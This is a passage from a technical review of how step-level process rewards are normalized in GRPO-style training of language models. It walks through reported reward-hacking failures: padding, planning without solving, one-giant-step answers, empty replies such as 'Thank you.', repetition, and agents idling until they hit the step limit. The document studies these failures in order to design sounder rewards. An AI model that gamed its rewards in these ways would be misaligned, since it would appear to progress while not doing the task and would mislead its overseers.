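Chen and colleagues give a general reason for comparing steps at the same position. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. If scores at position $t$ average $\mu_t$, a step at that position has an expected pooled reward of $(\mu_t-\mu)/\sigma$, which is nonzero whenever $\mu_t$ differs from $\mu$. Easy opening steps therefore gain credit because of their position. When attempts have different lengths, the positions that more of them reach also have more weight in $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu_t$ instead of $\mu$ removes this bias.

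It also makes the average normalized reward at each position zero by construction. Continuing therefore brings no more reward on average than stopping, which removes the general incentive to add steps. Any reward for finishing has to come from a separate outcome reward.

*MICA* (2026) trains models for emotional-support conversations. It reports that the immediate rewards for single replies have fairly stable distributions across turns, which makes pooling them reasonable. According to the paper, neither pooled nor same-turn normalization is sufficient alone, so it uses a weighted mixture of the two.

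### SPRO and the Masked Step Advantage

*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents SPRO, which compares answers at the same step index. Each step is a single token, so SPRO needs no rule for splitting text into steps, and an answer's step count is its length in tokens.

SPRO computes each token's process reward from the model itself, without a PRM. The reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the token's probabilities under the current model and the reference model. SPRO adds up these rewards from the start of the answer to token $t$. The Masked Step Advantage compares this total with those of the other answers at the same token index, ignoring answers that have already ended. Training also uses an outcome reward.

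The running total is a second change from the original formula, and for padding it may matter as much as the comparison. It covers rewards leading up to token $t$ instead of those after it, so rewards for later text do not enter an earlier token's process advantage. Padding at the end of an answer therefore can't offset the penalty for an error in the middle the way it did in B′.

The main experiments started from a 7B model, with four answers per question, and compared SPRO with outcome-supervised GRPO and with PRIME.

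| Method | Average test accuracy | Answer length on MATH | Answer length on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-supervised GRPO | 34.2% | 927 | 2,028 |
| PRIME | 36.0% | 920 | 1,731 |
| SPRO | 38.6% | 685 | 1,349 |

SPRO scores 4.4 percentage points higher than GRPO, a relative gain of 12.9%. Its answers were roughly a quarter to a third shorter on these two benchmarks. The paper attributes the shorter answers to the comparison at each step, but SPRO and PRIME also get their rewards from different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of that comparison.

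An ablation comes closer, although its evidence about padding that a PRM scores highly is indirect because its rewards are not PRM scores. With token rewards from the model itself and PRIME's way of grouping them, accuracy fell from 35.6% at update 120 to 11.4% at update 160. Adding running totals delayed the drop, but accuracy still fell from 38.4% at update 400 to 11.1% at update 412. Answer lengths became erratic in both failed runs. Only the version that also compared answers at the same index remained stable, with 39.9% accuracy at update 596.

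Chen and colleagues isolate the effect of normalization more cleanly. Their agents answer questions by searching, and each turn's reward is the change it causes in the model's probability of the correct answer. IGPO, an earlier method, pools these rewards over all turns and sums them with a discount, much as the original GRPO formula does. Switching only to same-turn normalization raised average accuracy on four multi-step question sets from 44.88% to 46.27%, just above the 46.02% of outcome-supervised GRPO. Rescaling the sums by their number of terms raised it to 46.71%. The gains are modest, and because a useless search already gets a reward of about zero, the test is better evidence about positional bias than about padding.

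### When the same index means different things

Two answers can be doing different things at the same step. *RTPO* (2026) shows that if all the attempts are in the same state at a given turn, the group average is a valid baseline for that turn, apart from the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. This guarantee no longer holds once the attempts have diverged. The pooled baseline that Wang and colleagues analyze in *SocialRL* has the same problem, because it is the same whether a conversation is going well or failing. The resulting noise is worse in long conversations.

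Chen and colleagues measured how similar the contexts of different attempts at the same question were. Contexts from the same turn had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.38 for contexts from different turns, so the turn index is useful. But same-turn similarity fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth, so the index becomes less informative at later turns.

Padding near the start can exploit this mismatch. Suppose answer F restates the question in a step scored 0.9 and then repeats A's three steps, so its scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If A and F form a group, their first steps tie. At index 2, F's copy of A's first step is compared with A's harder second step, so F gets +0.15 and A gets −0.15 before division. Their third steps tie, and F's last step gets zero because it has no counterpart. F comes out ahead because the restatement delays the same work by one step.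 Its gain is larger than under the pooled mean, where the centered totals would be +0.09 for F and −0.09 for A.

Fewer answers remain for comparison at late steps because the shorter ones have ended. Unless two answers tie for longest, the longest eventually has no others to compare with. SPRO sets the Masked Step Advantage to zero there, and Chen and colleagues do the same with their normalized turn reward. When two answers remain and their scores differ, dividing by the standard deviation makes the normalized rewards +1 and −1, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.001. A group of four can be down to two answers early.

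*TRIP-Bench* (2026), which also trains agents on long dialogues, normalizes a turn only if at least half of the attempts reach it. Chen and colleagues accept smaller groups and argue that the resulting noise matters little, because a few unusually long attempts will probably have outcomes that differ sharply from the rest, so the outcome reward will dominate. This is plausible for an agent that keeps searching after the others have answered, but the argument fails for a model that solves the problem and then pads, because its outcome is the same as that of the attempts that stopped. Padding beyond the last shared step receives neither a step reward nor a penalty.

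## What happened when models were trained on normalized step rewards

The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) restates the process-supervised GRPO formula and says that rewards for each step improve performance on complex, multi-step problems. Most of the training runs that used a similar formula went badly. Some models wrote ever shorter answers, one put its whole solution into a single step, and others stopped solving the task. These runs all differ from the original method, so how well their results apply to it depends on whether they sum the rewards of later steps, what they subtract for each step, and whether they divide by a standard deviation.

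### A later collapse under PPO

Gao and colleagues ran the closest test. They trained a 1.5B model with raw step scores, and its accuracy on MATH fell to 11.16% after one epoch. In another run, they trained the same model with scores normalized as Shao and colleagues proposed, a variant they call PR-Normed.

After two epochs the model answered 29.66% of the MATH test problems correctly when it always chose its most likely token, and 27.14% when it sampled. Training on the outcome reward alone did about as well, reaching 30.58% and 27.05% after five epochs. With normalized step rewards, accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch and ended at 12.36% and 12.84%. Normalization therefore only delayed the collapse, and the step rewards had brought no clear gain even before it.

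The training used PPO instead of GRPO, and a right answer still earned a separate reward with a weight of 5. An extra step should still be worth about $(s-\mu)/\sigma$ under PPO, because PPO also credits a token with later rewards and its critic is a proper baseline. The outcome reward should have made padding less attractive, but dividing by $\sigma$ can weaken that effect. In the group of A and B, where $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma \approx 0.245$, a padding step scored 0.9 has a normalized reward of 1.22. If the outcome reward keeps its weight of 5, it takes five such steps to earn more than a right answer does, compared with six when raw scores are used.

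Gao and colleagues describe the result only as training instability, and their paper does not establish that the model padded its answers. It plots answer length and step count for the runs with the outcome reward, the learned outcome model and the raw step scores, but not for PR-Normed. Padding would explain the instability, but so would answers that stop too early or noise magnified by a small $\sigma$.

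### Thinking without solving

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM built on PRM800K, sampling eight answers to each problem. When they summed the PRM's scores over later steps, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five math benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. A second run also collapsed at update 25, although it added rewards from an answer checker on a tenth of the problems. Replacing the sum with the lowest score kept both setups stable for 200 updates.

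The model trained on summed step rewards learned to talk about problems without solving them. When asked to add three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps that named useful identities and described how to combine them, but it never put in a number. A training example in the paper shows why. The answer has three planning steps, scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, followed by six solution steps, scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. (This PRM can give negative scores.) Before any baseline is subtracted, the returns-to-go, which add each step's score to all later scores, are 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps. They are negative for all six solution steps, including the one that scored 0.90.

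PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, normally subtracts the same number from every token's return, however many steps the answer has, and does not divide by $\sigma$. These runs are therefore closer to the plain sum than to the original formula. To work out what pooled normalization would have done in this example, suppose the group also contains an answer that stops after the same three planning steps.

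| Answer | Steps | Sum of scores | Centered total | First-token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 3 | 2.71 | +1.40 | +2.19 |
| Planning and solution | 9 | 2.54 | −1.40 | −2.19 |

The planning-only answer's plain sum is only 0.17 higher than the full answer's. Centering widens the gap to 2.80 because it subtracts the pooled mean of 0.44 nine times from the full answer but three times from the planning-only answer. Normalization would have strengthened the incentive for this exploit. The same effect put answer D, which stopped after one good step, ahead of A.

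### One enormous step

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues did subtract an average for every step, and the model learned to write only one. Their equation 8 can be written in the notation used here as

$$A_{i,t} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k\neq i} R_k + \sum_{j \text{ from } t \text{ on}} \gamma^{\,j-t}\,\bigl(r^*_{ij} - b_i\bigr), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{1}{K_k}\sum_{l} r^*_{kl}.$$

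$R_i$ is the checker's reward and $\gamma$ a discount factor. The starred rewards are PRM scores reweighted so that they add up to roughly the answer's lowest score. The number $b_i$ is the average reward per step in the other answers. (The printed sum runs up to the maximum length in tokens, but the paper's explanation only works if the program subtracts $b_i$ once for each step the answer actually contains.)

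This happened because the baseline is biased against steps. If two answers have the same total reward, the baseline subtracts more from the one with more steps. The model learned to avoid the double line breaks that separate steps and to write one very long step instead. In the paper's example, the model tries to find the length of a median in a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. The PRM gives the entire solution a single score. The solution misplaces the triangle in the coordinate plane and gets $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, instead of 30.

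The explanation also requires $b_i$ to be positive, which it might not be, since the PRM's scores can be negative. If we ignore discounting and the checker's reward, an answer with lowest score $m_i$ has a first-token advantage of about $m_i - K_i b_i$. Suppose the other answers have five steps each and the same lowest score as this one.

| Steps in the answer | Lowest scores 0.5, so $b_i = 0.1$ | Lowest scores −0.5, so $b_i = -0.1$ |
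|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

When the average is negative, the same formula rewards extra steps. The one-step answers suggest that the average was positive for most of the run, which is plausible for a model that already solved most problems of this kind. The preference for one-step answers also grows stronger as they become more common. Once the other answers have only one step, $b_i$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and a two-step answer with the same lowest score gets −0.5, while a one-step answer gets zero.

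This is the most direct evidence that subtracting an average for each step can change how many steps a model writes, and so is not a neutral baseline. The original formula would not necessarily lead to one-step answers as well. With ordinary PRM scores, an extra step adds both its own score and another deduction to the sum, and these cancel out if the step is average. With the reweighted rewards, an extra step usually adds almost nothing to the sum but still brings the deduction. The original formula lacks this general bias against steps, but it also rewards merging steps that score below the mean.

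### Empty answers and repetition

PURE's other failures had less to do with the baseline. When Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM rewards alone, even the version based on the lowest step score broke down. At update 270, the PRM reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, and the model answered mathematics questions with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it didn't mark a polite opening as an error even when no solution followed. Every run without a checker failed in the same way. Adding checked answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems made training stable.

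Subtracting the group mean would not prevent this. If the PRM scores "Thank you." higher than the average reasoning step, the answer gets a positive advantage. Because it has only one step, it has no difficult step whose low score could offset that advantage.

Another run, which started from Qwen2.5-7B and doubled the PRM rewards, ended in repetition. Up to update 360, the long and repetitive answers were mostly wrong. At update 361, the checker began to accept some answers that were highly repetitive or hit the length limit, because their final results were right. The outcome reward itself then reinforced the useless text, and training collapsed four updates later. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such answers a reward of zero, but the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which their repetition measure could not detect.

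### Shorter answers without a sum

In two other experiments, answers got shorter even though neither summed rewards over later steps. *PRPO* splits each answer into segments at up to five points where the model was most uncertain about the next token. Each token gets its segment's normalized score plus a term for the outcome. A 7B model trained on the process scores alone gave shorter and shorter answers until it produced only short, meaningless strings.

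The paper also compares two ways of normalizing rewards on a 1.5B model. The model reached 64.4% on MATH with a fixed mean and standard deviation. With statistics computed from the sampled answers, it reached 64.0% and then fell to nearly 0% from the sixth epoch. The paper attributes this collapse to sound but lower-scoring segments, which become outliers with extremely negative advantages once the model is fairly good.

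The collapse fits the idea that a small $\sigma$ magnifies harmless differences. Suppose eight answers have six segments each, and 47 of the 48 segments score 0.95 while one scores 0.7. If the statistics cover the whole group, the low-scoring segment gets a normalized reward of $-\sqrt{47} \approx -6.9$, and it would get the same reward if it scored 0.94. With the fixed statistics, a score of 0.7 gives +0.69. The outcome term cannot offset the −6.9, because it never exceeds 4, even with the paper's penalty for long answers. The collapse is weak evidence about padding, because the splitting rule left almost no room for extra steps.

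*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) is one of the few papers that plot step counts. It trained an 8B model to solve mathematics problems with images and tested two ways of adding step scores to GRPO. One adds the answer's average step score to its outcome reward. The other gives step $j$ the advantage

$$A_{ij} = r_{ij}\,\frac{\bar r_i - \text{mean}(\bar r)}{\text{std}(\bar r)} + \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

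In both runs, the answers became shorter and had fewer steps, and accuracy stayed below that of ordinary GRPO. The paper attributes this to the PRM's training labels. In a wrong solution, the steps after the first error rarely lead to a correct result, so the PRM learned to give late steps lower scores, and the model trained on those scores learned to leave late steps out.

Neither variant uses a pooled mean or a sum, so they don't test the original formula. The second variant can also penalize better steps more. In an answer whose average is one standard deviation below the group's, a step scored 0.9 gets −0.9 from the process term, while a step scored 0.3 gets only −0.3. The PRM's tendency to score late steps low would still matter under pooled normalization, because the model could get a higher reward by stopping before late steps that score below $\mu$.

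### Why making the reward smaller doesn't help

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the most extensive experiments on dividing by $\sigma$. It covers 74 training configurations, mainly of Qwen3 agents with 1.7B to 8B parameters on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program gave the prediction a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The step reward was $\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, with $\lambda = 0.1$, while completing the task earned a reward of 10.

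All eleven runs that kept this small reward and divided by the standard deviation as usual collapsed, even though the differences in the reward add up to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly, using all 50 steps and completing no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises does not simply stay in a dark room.

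The explanation lies in groups where every attempt fails. No attempt earns the task reward, so the rewards differ only through the prediction term. Write $d$ for a change in prediction score, $\bar d$ for the average change in the group and $\sigma_d$ for its standard deviation. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, the normalized reward is

$$\frac{\lambda d - \lambda \bar d}{\lambda\,\sigma_d} = \frac{d - \bar d}{\sigma_d}.$$

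When every attempt in a group fails, normalization cancels the coefficient $\lambda$ on the prediction term. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doesn't weaken the signal, unless the standard deviation becomes so small that the constant added to prevent division by zero matters. When some attempts succeed, the task reward accounts for most of the spread and the prediction term stays small. If one of four attempts earns a task reward of 10 and the others earn 0, the standard deviation is 4.3, so normalization shrinks a difference of 0.1 between two failed attempts to 0.02.

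Wang tested the cancellation with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in failed groups were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend as $\lambda$ increased, and final success rates were 0% or 1%. Advantages this large are possible only because the program pools individual steps. A group of four attempts contains up to 200 steps, and one value among 200 can lie about 14 standard deviations from the mean, compared with at most 1.5 for one value among four.

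The decisive comparison changed only the normalization. These are success rates for the 4B model, averaged over the last six checks during training.

| Prediction reward | Normalization | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Subtract mean, divide by $\sigma$ | 49.5% |
| Yes | Subtract mean, divide by $\sigma$ | 1.0% |
| Yes | Subtract mean only | 51.6% |
| No | Subtract mean only | 52.6% |
| Yes | Subtract mean, divide by $\sigma$, drop groups where all attempts failed | 39.6% |

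Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the model still did no better with the prediction reward than without it. Dropping the failed groups prevented most of the damage, which supports the explanation. Removing the division after a model had collapsed did not reverse the collapse, and the model stayed at 0% in eleven consecutive checks.

Only some step rewards cause success to collapse when divided by $\sigma$. A reward for the agent's own reported confidence soon became nearly constant and left the success rate at 49.5%. Random rewards with the same spread as the prediction reward lowered it to 23.4%, but success did not collapse to zero because the agent could not learn to control them. Most configurations ran only once, so small differences mean little, but a collapse to zero success at all three model sizes is hard to attribute to chance.

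This method does not sum the rewards of later steps, so its results cannot show whether an early token gains from padding that follows it. They do confirm that the size of a score difference can stop mattering after the division by $\sigma$. With the original formula, this can happen in any group, because there is no outcome reward that could make up most of the spread.

Groups without a single success are common in mathematics too. In *VeriGate*, a 1.5B model failed on all sampled answers for 45.6% of problems in MATH and 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH set. One epoch of GRPO lowered these shares by only about five percentage points.

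The formula for GUI agents avoids the cancellation by normalizing outcomes and step scores separately, then multiplying the step part by 0.5. In a failed group, everything still depends on the step scores, but the coefficient limits their size. When Wang similarly normalized the two rewards separately, the agents did not collapse, but two runs reached only 27.9% and 32.1% in the final evaluation, below comparable runs without the prediction reward. Shang and colleagues got better results than with outcomes alone, most likely because their step scores track progress on the task, whereas an agent can earn Wang's prediction reward by doing nothing useful, which makes its observations easy to predict.

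### Summing first and normalizing afterwards

Summing step scores before normalizing them, rather than after, changes the incentive to pad. For each step, *VeriGate* adds up the raw scores from that step onwards, then normalizes these returns over all steps in the group. It does this only when every answer is wrong and uses ordinary GRPO otherwise.

The same mean return is now subtracted once from every token, however many steps follow. Except that each answer contributes to the mean, this is a proper baseline, so it leaves the incentive to pad the same as under the plain sum. For example, if answer A has step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a copy that adds three useless steps scored 0.1 each raises the sum from 2.1 to 2.4.

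| First-token advantage | A | A with three steps scored 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize, then sum (original formula) | +1.96 | −1.96 |
| Sum, then normalize (*VeriGate*) | +1.36 | +1.74 |

The original formula penalizes this padding heavily because 0.1 is far below the pooled mean of 0.5. With the order reversed, the padded answer scores higher.

*VeriGate* argues that its advantages are harder to exploit because they don't change when a habit of the model shifts or rescales all the returns for a question by the same amount. That doesn't cover padding, which raises only the padded answer's returns. The paper still reports less reward hacking than with methods that combine the PRM scores into one reward per answer, and average accuracy gains of about 20% for a 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model. Restricting the PRM to failed groups probably helps, because padding gets no extra reward when the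 checker can tell the answers apart.

Cheng and colleagues also tried normalizing returns after summing, using their reweighted rewards. The run did about as well as their other variants for the first 150 updates. With those rewards, an extra step adds little to the sum, so it matters much less whether normalization comes before or after summing.

### Length inflation and truncated exploration

*Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes both kinds of failure to a "cumulative trap" in GRPO's sum over later steps, which leads to either length inflation or truncated exploration, depending on the sign of the step signal. The paper's method, PASS, divides by length to avoid this. It gave more accurate answers than the corresponding GRPO baseline both on mathematics, with a PRM, and on questions that require several facts, with a distillation signal that compares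 the model with a teacher model.

The effect of the sign can be derived for rewards that aren't centered. Positive PRM scores reward every further step, as with the plain sum. A distillation signal may be the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the model's own. Averaged over text that the model writes, this is never positive, so further steps lower the total reward on average, and stopping early avoids this.

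Centering removes this difference between the two signals because it gives the average step a reward of zero in both cases. Each step's reward then has the sign of $s-\mu$, which varies from step to step, so a single run could show both failures at once. Answer E, for example, omits the hard part and adds padding. This could be invisible in a plot of average length if the added and omitted steps roughly balance.

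Wang, Tian and colleagues also object to pooling process, outcome and format rewards before normalizing, and PASS normalizes them separately. Their objection is consistent with the cancellation in failed groups, but the separately normalized prediction reward gave weak results, which suggests that separation alone is not enough.

### How close the runs come to the original formula

| Run | Sums later rewards | Subtracts an average for each step | Divides by $\sigma$ | Steps after training |
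|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, PR-Normed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Cheng and colleagues, plain sum | Yes | No | No | Planning without solving |
| Cheng and colleagues, equation 8 | Yes | Yes | No | One very long step |
| *PRPO*, statistics from sampled answers | No | Yes | Yes | At most about six by design |
| Wang, prediction reward | No | Yes | Yes | Up to the 50-step limit |

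The claim that subtracting an average for each step changes the number of steps rests mainly on equation 8. The claim that dividing by $\sigma$ turns tiny differences into strong training signals has better support, because Wang removed only the division. The PR-Normed result is consistent with the prediction that centering weakens the incentive to pad without removing it, but the collapse was delayed and the step counts are unknown, so other explanations also fit.

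No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with the original formula, recorded its step counts and compared it with a run that differed only in the normalization. This gap is not surprising, since Sullivan and Koller could name only a few papers that use step-level rewards in GRPO. A simple test would be to train the same model with the same PRM on raw, centered and fully normalized scores, then count how many steps each version writes and how many of them are unnecessary.

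## Clipping and differencing step rewards, and what normalization does to them

Gao and colleagues, whose run with normalized step scores collapsed from the third epoch, also proposed two changes to the scores, called Clip and Delta. Both stop an answer's total reward from growing with its number of steps. Process-supervised GRPO subtracts an average from each step's reward, which makes the total depend on the number of steps again. Gao and colleagues tested the changes with PPO, which does not do this subtraction.

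### Clip

Clip replaces each step score with

$$\min(r_{ij}-\eta,\;0),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold fixed before training. A step that scores $\eta$ or more earns zero, and a step that scores less loses the difference. No answer can total more than zero, however many steps it has. With $\eta = 0.7$, the scores of answer A (0.9, 0.6, 0.6) become 0, −0.1 and −0.1, which add up to −0.2. A′, which is A followed by three padding steps scored 0.9, also totals −0.2. B (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) totals −0.8.

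Padding that scores above the threshold receives zero reward. In the 146-point answer about the number sequence, "Find known numbers" (0.97) would receive zero and the emoji (0.20) would receive −0.50. When Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps to an existing solution or repeated one of its middle steps, Clip kept the return from rising, and longer repetitions lowered it further.

### Delta

Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one and drops the score of the last step:

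$$\delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} r_{ij}-r_{i,j+1} & \text{if } j<K_i-1,\\ r_{ij} & \text{if } j=K_i-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } j=K_i.\end{cases}$$

Summing from step $j$ onwards gives

$$(r_{ij}-r_{i,j+1})+(r_{i,j+1}-r_{i,j+2})+\dots+(r_{i,K_i-2}-r_{i,K_i-1})+r_{i,K_i-1}=r_{ij},$$

because every score after $r_{ij}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The whole answer therefore totals $r_{i1}$, the score of its first step, and A, B and A′ all total 0.9. Each token's return is its own step's score plus the outcome reward, and tokens in the last step get only the outcome reward. Later padding can no longer excuse an earlier error, since later scores do not enter an earlier token's return.

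Most difference rewards measure progress by subtracting the previous score from the current one. Delta subtracts the next score instead, so a step gets a higher reward when the step after it is worse. This is why B's first step gets 0.6 and A's only 0.3. Delta's rewards make sense only after summing, so it would be a mistake to use them in a method that credits each step with its own reward alone.

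Delta's bound on the total also does not, by itself, remove the incentive to pad. PPO leaves earlier rewards out of a token's return on the assumption that the token cannot affect them. Under Delta it can, because the reward for step $j$ contains $-r_{i,j+1}$, which depends on text the model has not yet written. In A′, the deductions that hold the total at 0.9 fall on the second and third steps of the solution, before the model decides whether to pad. At that decision, stopping earns no further process reward, while the first padding step has a return of 0.9. This is a weaker incentive than under the plain sum, which would give 2.7 there. Clipping the scores first removes the incentive, because a clipped score is never positive.

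### Results under PPO

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five epochs with each version and tested the final model on MATH.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, most likely token each time | Accuracy, sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome reward and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome reward, Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

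The clearest result is that all three new versions remained stable for the full five epochs, while raw and normalized step scores both ruined this model. The gains over the outcome reward are small. On the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, the best gain with greedy decoding is 0.86 points, or 43 more problems solved, and Delta alone solves 5 more. The standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies is about 0.9 points if their errors are independent, and less if they tend to fail on the same problems. The paper gives one result per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

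The gains with sampled tokens are larger, between 0.91 and 1.35 points. With the outcome reward alone and 8,192 answers per batch, sampling eight answers to each question instead of one raised sampled accuracy by a similar amount, from 25.82% to 27.05%.

The combined version was also used to train five other models with 1.5B or 7B parameters. Across all six models, it changed MATH accuracy with greedy decoding by between −0.42 and +0.86 points compared with the outcome reward alone. With sampling, accuracy rose for every model, by 0.41 to 1.84 points and 1.24 on average, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries changed by only 0.12 points on average, so the step rewards seem to make models more consistent on problems they can already solve.

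### Centering after Clip

In a group of A, B and A′, the clipped scores have a pooled mean of −0.1, so subtracting it adds 0.1 to every step's reward. The centered totals are +0.1 for A, −0.5 for B and +0.4 for A′, so padding raises the total again. Dividing by $\sigma \approx 0.141$ gives first-token advantages of +0.71, −3.54 and +2.83. Each padding step adds 0.71 to the first-token advantage, compared with 0.89 when the program normalizes the raw scores.

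Clip still helps somewhat. Suppose a share $q$ of the steps in a group falls below the threshold by the same amount and the rest earn zero. After normalization the rewards are

$$\text{at or above } \eta:\ +\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}, \qquad \text{below } \eta:\ -\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

A padding step earns a reward of 0.33 at $q = 0.1$ and 0.10 at $q = 0.01$. This reward shrinks as low-scoring steps become rarer, and it never exceeds the reward for a sound step that also clears the threshold. With raw scores, rare padding that scored above real work earned 3.00 or more.

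At $q = 0.01$, every step below the threshold gets −9.95, whether it scored 0.69 or 0.10. *PRPO* hypothesizes that outlying negative rewards speed up the collapse of models trained on process rewards alone, and clipping followed by normalization produces such outliers whenever low scores are rare.

### Centering after Delta

Centering has the opposite effect on Delta. The 12 rewards in the same group add up to 2.7, so $\mu = 0.225$. Subtracting $\mu$ from each step's reward leaves A and B with totals of +0.225 each and A′ with −0.45. A and B tie although B's reasoning is worse, and A′ scores lower only because it has more steps.

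If every answer in a large group opens with a step that scores $r_1$, the pooled mean is $r_1/\bar K$, where $\bar K$ is the average number of steps. The centered total is then

$$r_1\left(1-\frac{K_i}{\bar K}\right).$$

If every answer's first step scores 0.9, an answer of twice the average length gets a total of −0.9 and one of half the average length gets +0.45, regardless of what the later steps contain. The amount subtracted from each step also grows as the average answer gets shorter, from 0.09 at ten steps to 0.45 at two. Hou and colleagues subtract one overall average because, for many of their rewards, the expected reward is fairly stable from step to step. Delta's rewards are much less even, since the second-to-last step gets its full score and the others get only differences or zero.

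In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of deduction led the model to write one very long step. With Delta, the incentive to use fewer steps would stop at two, because a one-step answer earns no process reward.

The penalty also falls on the wrong steps. After division by $\sigma \approx 0.327$, the three solution steps of A′ have advantages of −1.38, −1.61 and −0.92, while its three padding steps have +0.69, +1.38 and −0.69. Training would make the solution steps less likely and the first two padding steps more likely.

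Clipping before differencing avoids most of this. An answer's total is its clipped first score, which is zero for A, B and A′. The pooled mean is also zero, so centering changes nothing. If opening steps scored 0.5 and answers averaged ten steps, the mean would be −0.02, and each extra step would add only 0.02 to an answer's total before division. But a model can still avoid every step penalty by writing its whole solution as one step, because Delta never scores the last step.

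### Other orders of operation

The following table compares first-token advantages in the group of A, B and A′, with $\eta = 0.7$. In the third row, normalization comes first, so Clip cuts off the normalized rewards at zero.

| Order | Clip: A, B, A′ | Delta: A, B, A′ |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | −0.20, −0.80, −0.20 | +0.90, +0.90, +0.90 |
| Clip or Delta, then normalize steps | +0.71, −3.54, +2.83 | +0.69, +0.69, −1.38 |
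| Normalize steps, then Clip or Delta | −0.89, −3.58, −0.89 | +0.89, +0.89, +0.89 |
| Clip or Delta, then only divide by $\sigma$ | −1.41, −5.66, −1.41 | +2.75, +2.75, +2.75 |
| Clip or Delta, then normalize answer totals | +0.71, −1.41, +0.71 | 0, 0, 0 |

**Clipping after normalizing.** An extra step gets zero reward if it scores above the group's mean and a penalty of $(\mu-s)/\sigma$ if it scores below. The mean is now the threshold, and padding can move it. In a group of just A and B, the mean is 0.6 and A's last two steps get no penalty. Adding A′ raises the mean to 0.7, and those steps then get a penalty of 0.45 each, in both A and A′. Any group with unequal scores has some steps below the mean, so even flawless answers are penalized. With the fixed mean of 0.5 that *PRPO* uses, the threshold would not move, and the result would be ordinary Clip with $\eta = 0.5$, scaled up.

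Delta also works better after normalization. The mean cancels out of every difference and remains only in the reward for the second-to-last step, so the answer's rewards total $(r_{i1}-\mu)/\sigma$ regardless of length. Each token gets the normalized score of its own step, as in the GUI formula, except that tokens in the last step get zero. Adding a step doesn't change the advantages of earlier steps, except that the previous last step now gets its normalized score instead of zero. But if another step follows the added one, the added step's tokens get $(s-\mu)/\sigma$, where $s$ is its score, so training still reinforces high-scoring padding. This risk is smaller in Shang and colleagues' method, because an action scores high only if the agent executed it correctly and the stretch of actions it belongs to contributed to the task.

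If step rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ without subtracting the mean, an extra step earns zero or less under Clip, so A and A′ tie. Under Delta, the total does not depend on the number of steps. Raw scores gain nothing from this change, since an extra step would earn $s/\sigma$ and the total would be a rescaled plain sum. All of Clip's advantages are zero or negative, and all of Delta's are zero or positive if the PRM's scores are. Training therefore needs a separate baseline that does not depend on how many steps remain.

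Dividing by the group's standard deviation can still magnify tiny differences between step rewards, as in Wang's experiments, because a bound on the total reward does not control the spread of the individual rewards.

**Normalizing answer totals.** The program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the mean of the $G$ totals once and divides by their standard deviation. With Clip, high-scoring padding adds nothing to the total, and A and A′ correctly rank above B. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training no longer distinguishes good steps from bad ones. With Delta, each total reduces to the first step's score, which provides no signal in this group.

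*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar result for step rewards equal to the current score minus the previous one. When GRPO works with whole answers, these rewards reduce to one score for the final response. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, also normalizes one reward per attempt. It averages the step scores so that length alone earns nothing extra, though padding an attempt with high-scoring steps can still raise its average. It leaves per-step advantages to future work.

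To keep some step-level credit, the program could sum the clipped rewards from each step onwards and then normalize those sums, as *VeriGate* does with raw scores. Summing first preserves whatever incentive the sum has, which suits Clip because its sum does not reward padding.

### The pull towards stopping early

If no reward is positive, a model can avoid further penalties by stopping early. Answer D, which ends after A's first step, totals zero under Clip, while A totals −0.2. In a group of D, A and B, normalizing the totals gives +0.98, +0.39 and −1.37, so the unfinished answer scores highest.

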